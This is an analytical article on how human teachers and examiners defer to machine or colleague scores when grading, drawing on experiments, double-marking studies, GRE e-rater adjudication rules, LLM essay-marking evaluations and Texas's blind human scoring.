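Neither of these studies shows whether people correct a machine that is plainly wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in a subject they taught, with five answers and a list showing which were correct. They also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

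The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was correct. The researchers randomly varied whether the 5 appeared to come from a colleague or an AI grading system, so any difference between those groups comes from the label. They measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 in place was off by 3.

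| | Colleague label | AI label | Estimated effect of AI label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Lenient error (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

When the error was harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had made it. The paper's headline figure, a 22 per cent larger gap, is 0.300 divided by 1.384, where 0.300 is the difference after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted difference in means is 0.200, or about 14 per cent.

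The label had no detectable effect on the lenient error, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. A separate analysis that combined both versions found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. This is better evidence for the asymmetry than one result being significant and the other not.

The experiment found that teachers deferred more to AI than to humans only when the AI was too strict. The headline on the education news site EducationHQ, *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans even when it’s wrong*, is therefore too broad. The average gaps were larger for the lenient error than for the harsh one, whichever label the teachers saw.

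#### Why the label might matter

After giving a mark, teachers rated whoever had supposedly suggested the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasoning behind the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to look for mediators, or steps through which the label might have affected the marks. For each rating, they estimated how much the label changed the rating and how strongly the rating predicted the gap, then multiplied the two estimates.

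In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 effect, or about 73 per cent, and perceived responsibility for 0.143, or nearly half. These shares add up to more than the whole effect because the researchers estimated them separately and the ratings overlap. In the lenient version, all five ratings worked in the other direction. Teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague, and teachers who rated the source lower corrected the mark more.

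The evidence for the harsh version is weaker than these percentages suggest. Teachers rated the source after choosing a mark, so someone who had left the 5 unchanged may have called the grader competent to justify that choice. The paper is also inconsistent about these ratings. It reports that teachers thought colleagues more able than the AI in both versions, but it explains the harsh result by saying that the AI label raised perceived competence. Random assignment supports the effect of the label, but not any particular account of the teachers' reasons.

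#### Which teachers deferred more

The effect of the AI label on harsh errors was 0.463 among teachers younger than 51, 0.442 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly. It was small and indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. These comparisons are only suggestive because some of the confidence intervals overlap, but they give reason to doubt that people who are comfortable with technology will automatically be better at checking it.

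General scepticism about AI grading did not prevent the effect either. The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet on average they corrected a harsh mark less when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague.

#### Limits of the experiment

Each teacher marked a single invented exercise in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. No real student's mark depended on the answer, and the list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out. Teachers who miss an error under those conditions might miss more in a difficult essay, but they might also take more care when the mark counts. Because each teacher marked only one exercise, the experiment can't show whether deference grows with practice.

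The experiment also had no group of teachers who marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it can compare the influence of an AI's suggestion with that of a colleague's, but it can't measure the total influence of either.

### Why the Greek data give no clean value for w

Calculating w from the harsh version requires an assumption about the mark each teacher would have given without a suggestion. If that mark were always 8, the reported mark would be 8 − 3w and the gap would be 3w. The gap of 1.384 for a colleague's mark would then give a w of 0.46, and the gap of 1.584 for an AI's would give 0.53.

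But teachers may not mark that mechanically. Suppose they would have given an average of 7 without a suggestion, perhaps because they saw the wrong answer as a serious mistake. If nobody went above 8, a gap of 1.384 means an average mark of about 6.62. The suggestion then moved them only 0.38 of the 2 points from 7 to 5, so w is 0.19, less than half its value under mechanical marking.

The lenient version has the same problem. Several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when they mark. If teachers would have given the weak exercise a 3 anyway, part of the gap of 1.930 is ordinary generosity. The calculation also ignores the direction of errors, so it can count disagreement among teachers as anchoring. Unaided teachers who split evenly between 7 and 9 would average exactly 8, but their average gap from 8 would be 1.

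A comparison group that saw no suggestions would fix this. If unaided teachers averaged 7.6 and those who saw a suggested score of 5 averaged 6.5, the suggestion would have moved them 1.1 of the 2.6 points between 7.6 and 5, and w would be about 0.42.

Two registered trials include such a group. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to assign about 1,500 teachers to no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a short explanation. Some suggestions would be accurate and others not, so the trial could also show whether teachers can tell them apart. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned for 3,000 teachers to mark real student work. A third would have no AI, a third an untrained chatbot, and a third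 an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The registry entry, from January 2026, lists an end date of July 2026 and no results.

### Seeing a colleague's mark

British exam boards studied a closely related problem long before AI graders existed. An examiner re-marking a paper may be able to see the first examiner's marks and comments. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners re-mark 200 papers, half with the original marks and comments and half without. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely the examiners agreed with the original marks.

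In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) repeated the comparison on GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. For each subject, two senior examiners re-marked 200 papers between them with the earlier marks hidden and 200 with the marks visible.

| | English (40 marks), first mark hidden | English, visible | Classical Greek (60 marks), hidden | Classical Greek, visible |
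|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from first mark | 5.64 | 1.84 | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Exactly the same mark | 3% | 36% | 17% | 50% |

In the anchoring model, the distance between the two marks is multiplied by 1 − w, where w is the pull of the first mark on the second. The English figures give a w of 1 − 1.84 ÷ 5.64, or about 0.67, and the Greek figures give 0.66. Both pulls are large, and both came from a colleague's mark rather than a machine's score. Disagreements wide enough to need adjudication also became much rarer.

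The English averages are consistent with this. The senior examiners gave about three marks more than the original examiners when they marked blind, but only about half a mark more when they could see the original marks, though their own standards had presumably not changed between the two sets of papers.

A w of two-thirds probably overstates the influence of the number alone, because the examiners could also see comments. A comment may point out a strength that the second examiner would otherwise have missed, and agreeing for that reason is not mere deference. Vidal Rodeiro points out that the figures fit this explanation as well as they fit deference. Examiners marked five or six papers an hour whether or not they could see the earlier marks, so they don't seem to have skipped the reading. A reviewer can apparently check the work fully and still be strongly influenced by an earlier mark.

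#### What happens to accuracy

We need an independent standard to judge whether the second examiner is still useful, because agreement with the first mark can't show this. *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) used the marks of a senior examiner who marked the same papers without seeing anyone else's marks. Some pairs of examiners worked blind. In other pairs, the second examiner could see the first one's marks and comments. Fearnley then measured how much closer a pair's average was to the senior examiner's mark than a single examiner's mark was. The figures below are average distances from the senior examiner, in marks, for pairs matched on their past marking records.

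| | Single examiner | Average of pair | Gain from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, first mark hidden | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| English, visible | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Business Studies, hidden | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Business Studies, visible | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

When the second examiners could see the first marks, the benefit of a second opinion shrank in English and disappeared in Business Studies. Fearnley thought seeing the marks had probably led the second examiners to give marks closer to the first. In English, the two examiners' average marks differed significantly in five of the eight blind pairs, compared with two of the eight pairs in which the second examiner could see the first mark.

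The gains were small even for blind pairs, and different people took part in the hidden and visible conditions. The Business Studies examiners in the visible condition were unusually generous as a group, and averaging two generous marks can't remove their shared generosity. So anchoring may not explain the whole loss in Business Studies. The study is still valuable because it measures accuracy, which is what an organisation pays to improve when it adds a reviewer.

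Seniority did not clearly protect examiners from being influenced by marks they could see. Fearnley had a senior English examiner mark papers that showed the marks of two ordinary examiners. This senior examiner averaged 33.6, about one mark above the ordinary examiners' averages, while a senior examiner who worked blind averaged 35.1. With only one person in each condition, the difference could be because one was a stricter marker than the other.

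The psychologist Donald Laming offered an explanation that applies to people and machines alike. *Examiners' annotations*, a Cambridge Assessment article, summarises his view that when a mark scheme leaves an examiner uncertain, as it sometimes does, other information influences the decision, including what an earlier examiner wrote. English leaves more to judgment than Classical Greek, and English examiners moved by many more marks, but they closed about the same proportion of the gap. This small amount of evidence suggests that uncertainty affects how far apart two examiners start more than how much of the gap the second one closes. Uncertainty also can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers and still moved towards the earlier marks.

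### What is specific to machines

Much of the pull appears to occur even when the score comes from a person. In the only direct comparison, teachers who saw a harsh mark from a supposed colleague were on average 1.384 points from the fair mark, and labeling the harsh mark as AI-generated added 0.2 to 0.3 points. A prior score can also sway a machine. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared the scores that language models gave to answers, on a scale of 0 to 5, with and without a prior score in view. The prior scores were random and so contained no information about the answers, which makes the design better than most of the human studies at separating anchoring from sensible use of evidence.

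An engine can influence every rater in a programme, whereas a colleague influences only the few people who re-mark their work. This matters when several people score the same essay. If raters can't see the engine's score, their errors partly cancel when the programme averages their scores. If they can see it and each gives it a weight of one half, their own errors still partly cancel, but half of the engine's error is in every score, so averaging doesn't remove it.

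| Raters averaged | Error variance, blind | Error variance, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Seeing the engine's score makes the average rating more accurate when there are one or two raters. With three raters it makes no difference, and with ten it makes the error variance of the average almost three times as large. An organisation that adds reviewers for safety therefore gains much less from each extra person if they all see the same machine output first.

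A scoring engine's errors also follow a pattern. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite research by Ramineni and Williamson that found e-rater penalised language errors less severely than human raters did, tended to overvalue organisation and development, and occasionally undervalued content. Raters influenced by e-rater's scores would tend to adopt the same biases. Scoring more essays wouldn't cancel these out, whereas the quirks of many colleagues would partly offset one another.

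The pattern can also change suddenly when the model is upgraded. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that moving to a newer version in the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale. With a w of 0.4, a shift of that size would move human scores by about 5 per cent of the scale. Supervisors would see all the raters in a pool become stricter or more generous in the same week, although the raters' own standards hadn't changed.

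### When moving towards the machine helps

A good reply to these concerns is that a rater who moves towards the score of a more accurate machine will give better scores, and calling that a loss of independence misses the point of scoring. The scores can improve even if the machine is not more accurate than the rater.

Call the rater's average squared error V_R and the machine's V_M, and suppose their errors are independent and the rater's average zero. The average squared error of the reported score is then:

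(1 − w)² × V_R + w² × V_M

This is smaller than the rater's own error, V_R, whenever w is above zero and below 2V_R ÷ (V_R + V_M). If the rater and the machine are equally accurate, the limit is 1, so any partial move towards the machine's score reduces the error, and a w of 0.5 has the same benefit as averaging two independent scores. If the machine's average squared error is three times the rater's, the limit is 0.5, so a rater who gives the machine's score a weight of 0.25 still becomes more accurate. The raters who saw automated scores in the GRE experiment may therefore well have become more accurate as well as more reliable.

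The benefit depends on whether w suits the particular machine, and raters usually have no way of knowing what w should be. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that such agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so a good record elsewhere is a poor guide. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that two models could correlate equally well with human scores and still differ by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging several scores from one model made the result steadier but no more accurate, so raters should not treat consistency as evidence of accuracy.

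High correlation can also hide a bias that affects some students' grades. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten university exams. The agent's total marks correlated 0.97 with the human grader's but were 0.68 marks higher on average, even though it had structured rubrics. If the human marks were right, a reviewer with a w of 0.4 would give marks about 0.27 too high on average. This would make no difference to most students, but it could lift someone just below a grade boundary over it. The study therefore recommends AI grading as an aid to instructors and not as a replacement for them near those boundaries.

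Even where moving towards the machine's score makes a rater's score more accurate, it can create other problems for the programme. If the programme already averages the human and machine scores, the machine's score counts twice. With equal weights and a rater who moves halfway to the machine's score (w = 0.5), the machine supplies three-quarters of the result. When the rater and machine are equally accurate, the result has 0.625 times the error variance of a single score, compared with 0.5 times if the rater had scored blind. Software can also apply a chosen weight to every essay, while under anchoring the weight depends on the rater. Once the rater has blended the two scores, nobody can recover the rater's independent score.

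A rater who gives the machine a constant weight w also moves furthest toward its score where the two differ most, and those may be the essays on which its score should get the least weight. Ben-Simon and Bennett gave experts essays that a human rater and a version of e-rater had scored very differently. The experts saw both scores without knowing which was which, and could choose one or give their own. Their decisions correlated between 0.71 and 0.86 with the human scores, and between 0.28 and 0.58 with the machine's. A rater who had moved halfway toward the machine's score on those essays would usually have moved away from the score the experts preferred. This version of e-rater used the committees' weights, however, and an engine with better weights might have done better.

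## What do adjudication rules catch, and what do they miss?

When two scores for the same essay are too far apart, testing programmes settle the result through adjudication, which usually means another reading. This works well when only one scorer makes a mistake. If both make the same mistake, the scores agree and nobody looks again. This can happen when raters lean towards an engine's score, because they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

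### The GRE check-score rule

*Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) reports the research behind the GRE's adoption of e-rater in 2008. The researchers tested whether e-rater could replace one of the two human raters, using more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007 that each had two human scores. Overall, e-rater's scores were very similar to the human scores. But it scored essays from test-takers in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than people did, and averaging its scores with a human rater's would have carried much of that difference into the results. ETS therefore used e-rater only to decide which essays needed a second reading.

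Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research, put the threshold for that second reading at half a point. Raters gave whole-number scores, while e-rater's had decimals. If the rater gave a 4, that score stood when e-rater gave a 4.4, but a second person read the essay when e-rater gave a 4.6. If that person gave a 5, the final score was the average of the two human scores, 4.5. Some chapters describe the rule as an exact match between the human score and e-rater's rounded score, which has the same effect because 4.4 rounds to 4 and 4.6 rounds to 5.

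The GRE allowed two human raters to differ by a full point, so the half-point limit for the machine was strict. ETS chose it because, at that limit, no demographic group's results differed enough to cause concern. The researchers expected 41 per cent of essays on the issue task and 47 per cent on the argument task to need more than one human score. That means at least 141 human readings per hundred issue essays and 147 per hundred argument essays, compared with at least 200 when two people read every essay.

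Most of those extra readings don't correct a serious mistake. Raters can give only whole numbers, so someone who thinks an essay is worth 4.5 has to be off by half a point. That rounding and a little ordinary disagreement can easily push the gap between scores past the threshold.

### How much the check adds

To measure the value of the check, Bridgeman used 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. The final human score from one occasion served as the standard, and the question was how often different scoring methods came close to it on the other occasion. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection gives the results:

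| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check recovered 2.6 of the 3.7 percentage points that a programme would lose at the half-point level by dropping the second reader. This is better evidence than agreement on a single essay, because the standard came from different essays on another day. But human raters also set that standard, so a bias the engine shares with them would still look like accuracy.

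An older study in the same collection compared scores with evidence from outside the test for about 1,700 prospective graduate students. The average of two human scores correlated 0.38 with trained raters' scores for the students' coursework. The average of one human score and e-rater's correlated 0.33, only slightly better than one human score alone (0.31). For grades in writing-intensive courses, adding e-rater's score was almost as good as adding a second person's (0.33 against 0.34). That version of e-rater gave too many middling scores, so a better engine might have added more.

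### Averaging rules and wider thresholds

In their 2017 proposal for letting e-rater's score count, Breyer and colleagues used six samples of essays to compare six ways of calculating the score. The check-score rule was still in use at the time.

The GRE's current rule is less clear. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) states that evaluation on the six-point scale includes a score from e-rater, but its account of essay scoring gives no threshold and doesn't specify whether e-rater's score counts towards the result. *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a test-preparation guide from PrepScholar, states that the result is the mean of the human and machine scores if they "closely agree", and otherwise the mean of two human scores. However, it describes a test with two essays, and the GRE has had only one since September 2023.

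Averaging has also lost ground elsewhere. TOEFL has moved from averaging towards relying on its engine, and Texas uses routing.

Some people who rate AI output still use wider thresholds. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of the advice that language models give, two researchers each scored all 4,134 responses. They discussed a response only when their scores differed by two or more points on any dimension, sharing their scores and written reasons before agreeing on a final score. With a threshold that wide, one rater could score every response a point lower than the other without ever triggering a discussion. The researchers therefore tracked one-point gaps separately to look for systematic bias, as any programme with a wide threshold should.

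### A deliberately biased engine

Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested the check-score rule on the revised GRE in four phases. In phase I, they found that human scoring was consistent enough for building and evaluating an engine. In phase II, they compared eight versions of the engine for each of the two writing tasks. Some were specific to one essay question or a group of similar questions, while a generic version covered them all. The generic version was a good alternative to the specific ones. In phase III, they repeated the evaluation on people who took the test between March and June 2012 and confirmed that a generic engine was feasible.

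In phase IV, the researchers deliberately introduced a bias to simulate an engine trained on a less able group of test-takers. Adjudications rose by 5 to 8 per cent, yet the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before.

This probably follows from how the rule works. Suppose two people would give an essay a 4 and a 5, for an all-human score of 4.5. If an unbiased engine gives it 4.3, the first rater's 4 stands, half a point below the all-human score. If a biased engine gives it 4.6, a second person reads the essay and gives it a 5, so the final score is 4.5. Under this rule, a worse engine adds to the programme's reading time but does little damage to the scores.

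The engine can still do some harm even though its score never counts, because a human score avoids a second reading only if it is close to the engine's. If the engine gives 4.6 to an essay that deserves a 4, a rater's correct score of 4 triggers a second reading, but an incorrect 5 does not.

This effect is small as long as raters score blind. For the table, I assume that the engine scores half a point too high on average and that the raters' own errors average zero. I also assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for both the raters and the engine. In the averaging row, the result is the mean of all three scores whenever a second person reads the essay. In the middle row, every rater sees the engine's score and gives it a weight, w, of 0.4.

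| Rule | Average error in the final score |
|---|---|
| Check score, half-point threshold, raters blind | +0.04 |
| Check score, half-point threshold, raters see the engine's score | +0.23 |
| Averaging, one-point threshold, raters blind | +0.22 |

The check-score rule removes more than nine-tenths of the engine's bias when raters can't see the engine's score. If they can see it, about as much of the bias gets into the results as under averaging, even though officially only human scores count. The reassuring result from phase IV therefore applies only to programmes that hide the engine's score from raters.

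### Groups on which people and the engine differ

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated why e-rater and human raters differed on essays from certain demographic groups. An earlier paper that they wrote with Weng, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, gives average scores on the issue task for 2009 and 2010:

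| Group | Human | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |

On the argument task, e-rater scored essays by African American test-takers and by test-takers in Taiwan lower than human raters did, and the gaps were large enough that the researchers investigated those groups as well.

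The essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more language errors, but e-rater rated their organisation and vocabulary highly. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali suspected that coaching schools had taught people to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. Language alone is unlikely to be the cause, because essays from Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China, showed no such gap. The gap was also smaller on the argument task, where memorised text is harder to fit in. The coaching explanation is plausible, but both facts are indirect evidence for it.

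Five expert raters rescored 403 essays with unusually large gaps between human and machine scores. Ramineni and Williamson concluded that the human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a rater might cap an essay that never addresses the question at 2, however fluent it is. An engine that adds up features has no such cap, so fluent sentences keep raising the score.

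According to Ramineni and Williamson, the check-score rule and its threshold kept these differences from harming test-takers' scores. If human and machine scores had been averaged with equal weight, a difference of 0.45 would have raised the average score of test-takers in mainland China by roughly 0.2 points, and a one-point threshold would have missed most of it.

The researchers did not determine whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault. Adjudication can't settle that, because the second reader has the same training as the first. If raters unfairly marked down writing that sounded coached, two of them would agree and the low score would stand.

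### Errors that produce no disagreement

If the rater and the engine both overrate an essay by 1.5 points, their scores match and no threshold can catch the mistake. Partly shared errors cause a milder form of this problem. As the correlation between the two scorers' errors rises, the gaps between their scores shrink and the error of the average score grows. The table shows this for a one-point threshold and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.6 for both scorers. The last column covers essays that the rater has overrated by 1.2 points.

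| Correlation of errors | Essays flagged | Error of the averaged score | Chance of flagging an essay overrated by 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0.42 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.52 | 22% |
| 0.8 | under 1% | 0.57 | 2% |

The averaged score's typical error grew by a third while the share of flagged essays fell from 24 per cent to under 1 per cent, so a manager who saw the fall in flags would probably think that scoring had improved. A stricter threshold only partly helps. With a half-point limit, the rule flags 88 per cent of the overrated essays if the errors are independent, but only about a quarter of them if the correlation between the errors is 0.8.

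Programmes can't tell from the flagging rate how correlated the errors are. A half-point rule flags about 40 per cent of essays if σ is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.5, or if σ is 0.42 and the correlation is zero. The averaged score has an error of 0.52 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, but the programme's discrepancy records would look the same.

Under averaging, the gap between scores can also be a poor guide to error, even when the errors are independent. A rater and an engine can be two points apart and average exactly the right score, because one is a point too high and the other a point too low, or they can agree perfectly and both be a point too high. If they are equally accurate and their errors follow a bell curve, the size of the gap doesn't help predict the error of their average. A third score then improves the average as much on an essay picked at random as on a flagged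 one. A threshold works better in check scoring, because a large gap does make it more likely that the human score is wrong. Real scoring also includes blunders, such as a rater skipping a page, which produce both a large gap and a bad average, so a threshold is still worth having under averaging, mainly to catch them.

Blind raters' errors are probably less closely tied to an engine's than a correlation of 0.8 implies. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compared human and machine scoring of French essays. Its results for essays with weak agreement among human raters hint that people and machines respond to different things, which would make combining them useful. The engines' errors also seemed to depend on how many vocabulary mistakes the candidate had made.

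#### What a visible score does to the threshold

Suppose an essay deserves a 3 and the engine gives it 4.5. A rater who judges it correctly without seeing the engine's score gives it a 3. The gap is 1.5 points, so a one-point threshold triggers another reading. Now suppose the rater sees the engine's score and gives it a weight of 0.4. The rater reports 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.6. The gap is now only 0.9, so nobody else reads the essay. If the final score is the average of the two, the writer gets 4.05, more than a point too high.

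On a whole-number scale, an average of 3.6 means that about six raters in ten give a 4, which passes, and four in ten give a 3, which triggers another reading. Anchoring would therefore hide the engine's mistake more than half the time.

If seeing another score moves a rater's own score a fraction w of the way toward it, every gap is multiplied by 1 − w. This has the same effect as dividing the threshold by 1 − w. When w is 0.4, a one-point threshold works like a 1.67-point threshold under blind scoring, and the share of flagged essays in the example with independent errors falls from 24 to 5 per cent. Among British examiners who could see a colleague's marks and comments, w was about two-thirds. At that value, a one-point threshold would work like a three-point one.

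### Machine errors that a person should catch

#### Essays written to fool the engine

In an experiment that Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, ETS invited people to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly. The 27 writers expected it to overrate 30 of their essays, and it scored 26 of those higher than two human readers did. It was at least two points too high on 8 essays, between 1 and 1.5 points too high on 12, and half a point too high on the other 6. A rule that flags gaps of more than half a point would have caught 20 of the 26. A rule that flags gaps of more than one point would have caught the 8 largest errors and any of the 12 that were more than a point too high.

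ETS later added filters that check for problems such as heavy repetition or irrelevance and send those essays to people. In a test on GRE essays, filters of this kind caught 96 per cent of the issue essays and 93 per cent of the argument essays that people had scored zero. Because a filter checks the text directly, it can flag an essay even when the rater and the engine would have agreed on its score.

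#### Essays written by AI

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 200 GRE essays each. GRE raters scored them without knowing that AI had written any of them. E-rater's average was higher than the raters' for every model, as these examples show:

| Model | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
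|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave every GPT-4o essay at least a 5, but people gave 39 per cent of them a 4 or lower. The GRE's check-score rule would have sent at least those essays to a second reader. Under a rule that averages scores no more than one point apart, an essay with a 4 from a person and a 5 from e-rater would have received 4.5 without another reading.

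These models are old, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed. But the cause Hao (2026) describes in *AI-assisted Writing* doesn't depend on a particular model. AI can produce polished language without equally good reasoning, and Hao points out that this matters most for work written without supervision. A rater can catch the problem by following the argument, but one who sees the engine's score of 5 first and reads quickly may notice only the polish that led to it.

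#### Marks pulled to the middle

Newer systems have a different weakness. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led team had three language models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (May 2026) reports that the essays came from 125 students and already had moderated marks from human examiners.

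When examiners gave an essay 75 out of 100, all three models gave it several marks fewer on average, and when examiners gave 50, the models gave several more. Human and machine marks were closest around 60. The models also gave higher marks to essays with greater length, wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, although these features had almost no relationship with the human marks.

Part of this pull is the artefact that also affects rescoring, where papers with top marks tend to get lower ones when they are marked again. But this artefact can't easily explain the most extreme case, in which Gemini's marks for the Cambridge essays had only 0.47 times the spread of the human marks. If half the variance in the human marks were noise and Gemini had marked without error, the ratio would have been about 0.71.

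A threshold will often miss errors of this size. Suppose a university averages human and machine marks and reviews any essay where they differ by more than ten points. A human mark of 71 and a machine mark of 66 average 68.5, so the essay drops from a first to an upper second without a review. If the examiner also avoids high marks, even a much stricter threshold wouldn't help. In a doctoral simulation study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Boyer found that rater bias and variability affected the comparability of test scores most at the top and bottom of the scale.

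#### Asking another model

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem, because their errors overlap. In the OpRaise study, at least two of the three models chose the same degree class for more than 99 per cent of essays, so a university that sent essays to a person only when no two models agreed would send hardly any. Yet the models' combined mark matched the human degree class for only 63 per cent of essays at Cambridge, 53 per cent at Nottingham and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. The combined marks still tended towards the middle.

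Disagreement doesn't show who is right either. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared a human grader with a rule that passed a proof only if three AI judgments all passed it. The two differed on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 judged 40 of the disputed proofs blind and agreed with the human on 22 and the AI judges on 18. The sample is too small to distinguish this from an even split, and GPT-5.5 may share some of the AI judges' errors.

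Many of the disputes came from the scoring scale. In 32 of the 45 cases where the AI judges passed a proof that the human had failed, the human had given it a 4 or a 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a partly correct proof up to a pass or down to a 0 or 1.

### What agreement targets teach raters

According to *Rater effects*, a journal editorial, the standard way of dealing with raters' errors relies heavily on measures of agreement between raters. That gives raters a reason to predict the other score as well as judge the essay. Suppose a rater thinks an essay deserves a 6, the top score. The rater has learned how the engine usually scores such essays, and expects a 30 per cent chance of a 6, a 50 per cent chance of a 5 and a 20 per cent chance of a 4.

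| Rater gives | Chance of exact agreement | Chance of being within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the rater's own judgment) | 30% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

The rater does better on both measures by giving a 5. Hiding the engine's score on the essay doesn't remove this incentive, because the rater only needs to know how the engine tends to score, and feedback on past discrepancies could teach them that. Raters who followed the incentive would give too few top scores, as the engine does. The programme would then see fewer discrepancies because the raters' errors would be more correlated with the engine's.

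Even without a machine, two raters who each expect the other to avoid extreme scores both have a reason to avoid them. A kappa target weakens this incentive, because kappa gives less credit for agreement when scores hardly vary. If both raters gave every essay a 4, their exact agreement would be 100 per cent, but kappa would give them no credit.

There is good evidence that raters sometimes behave in ways that fit this account, but much less evidence that agreement targets are the cause. Zhang lists not using the ends of the scale among the known errors of human raters. The Californian raters in Hoskens and Wilson's study drifted towards the mean while supervisors received feedback on severity, but the cause is unclear. A careful rater who is unsure could also choose a middling score without thinking about being monitored.

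Agreement targets could also penalise raters for scoring correctly. A rater who happens to receive many essays with memorised passages, and marks them down as the rubric requires, will disagree with an overgenerous engine more often than colleagues do. If supervisors treat a high discrepancy rate as a sign of poor work, that rater has a reason to become more generous on the essays where the engine most needs correcting. A supervisor can check whether the rater or the engine is wrong by having experts score a sample of the disputed essays without seeing either score.

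## What does Texas show about hiding machine scores from reviewers?

An organisation can prevent anchoring by hiding the machine's output until the reviewer has finished. Texas does this in its annual school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). In spring 2024, people scored 28 per cent of the roughly 9.7 million written answers from the reading tests. They did not see the machine's scores, and their own scores became final.

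The Texas Education Agency's question-by-question results are the fullest public record of blind review at this scale. They show that blind review is practical for 2.7 million responses. But Texas had no comparison group of raters who could see the engine's scores, so the results can't show how much hiding the scores changed raters' judgment. Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, also analysed its performance, so the study is not an independent evaluation.

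### Three routes to a person

Each student answered two short questions and wrote one essay. The short answers were worth one or two points. Raters scored essays from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. A response could reach a person by any of three routes:

| Route | Short answers | Essays | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
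| Unusual response | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

"Confidence" here is an estimate of how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score. A statistical model calculates it from the pattern of the engine's outputs. If the engine gives a score of 1 a probability of 48 per cent and a score of 2 a probability of 46 per cent, the response is close to the border between the two scores and the estimate will probably be low. The tenth of responses with the lowest estimates go to a person. In 2024 more than a tenth did, because Texas used two versions of the engine in turn and a low estimate from either was enough.

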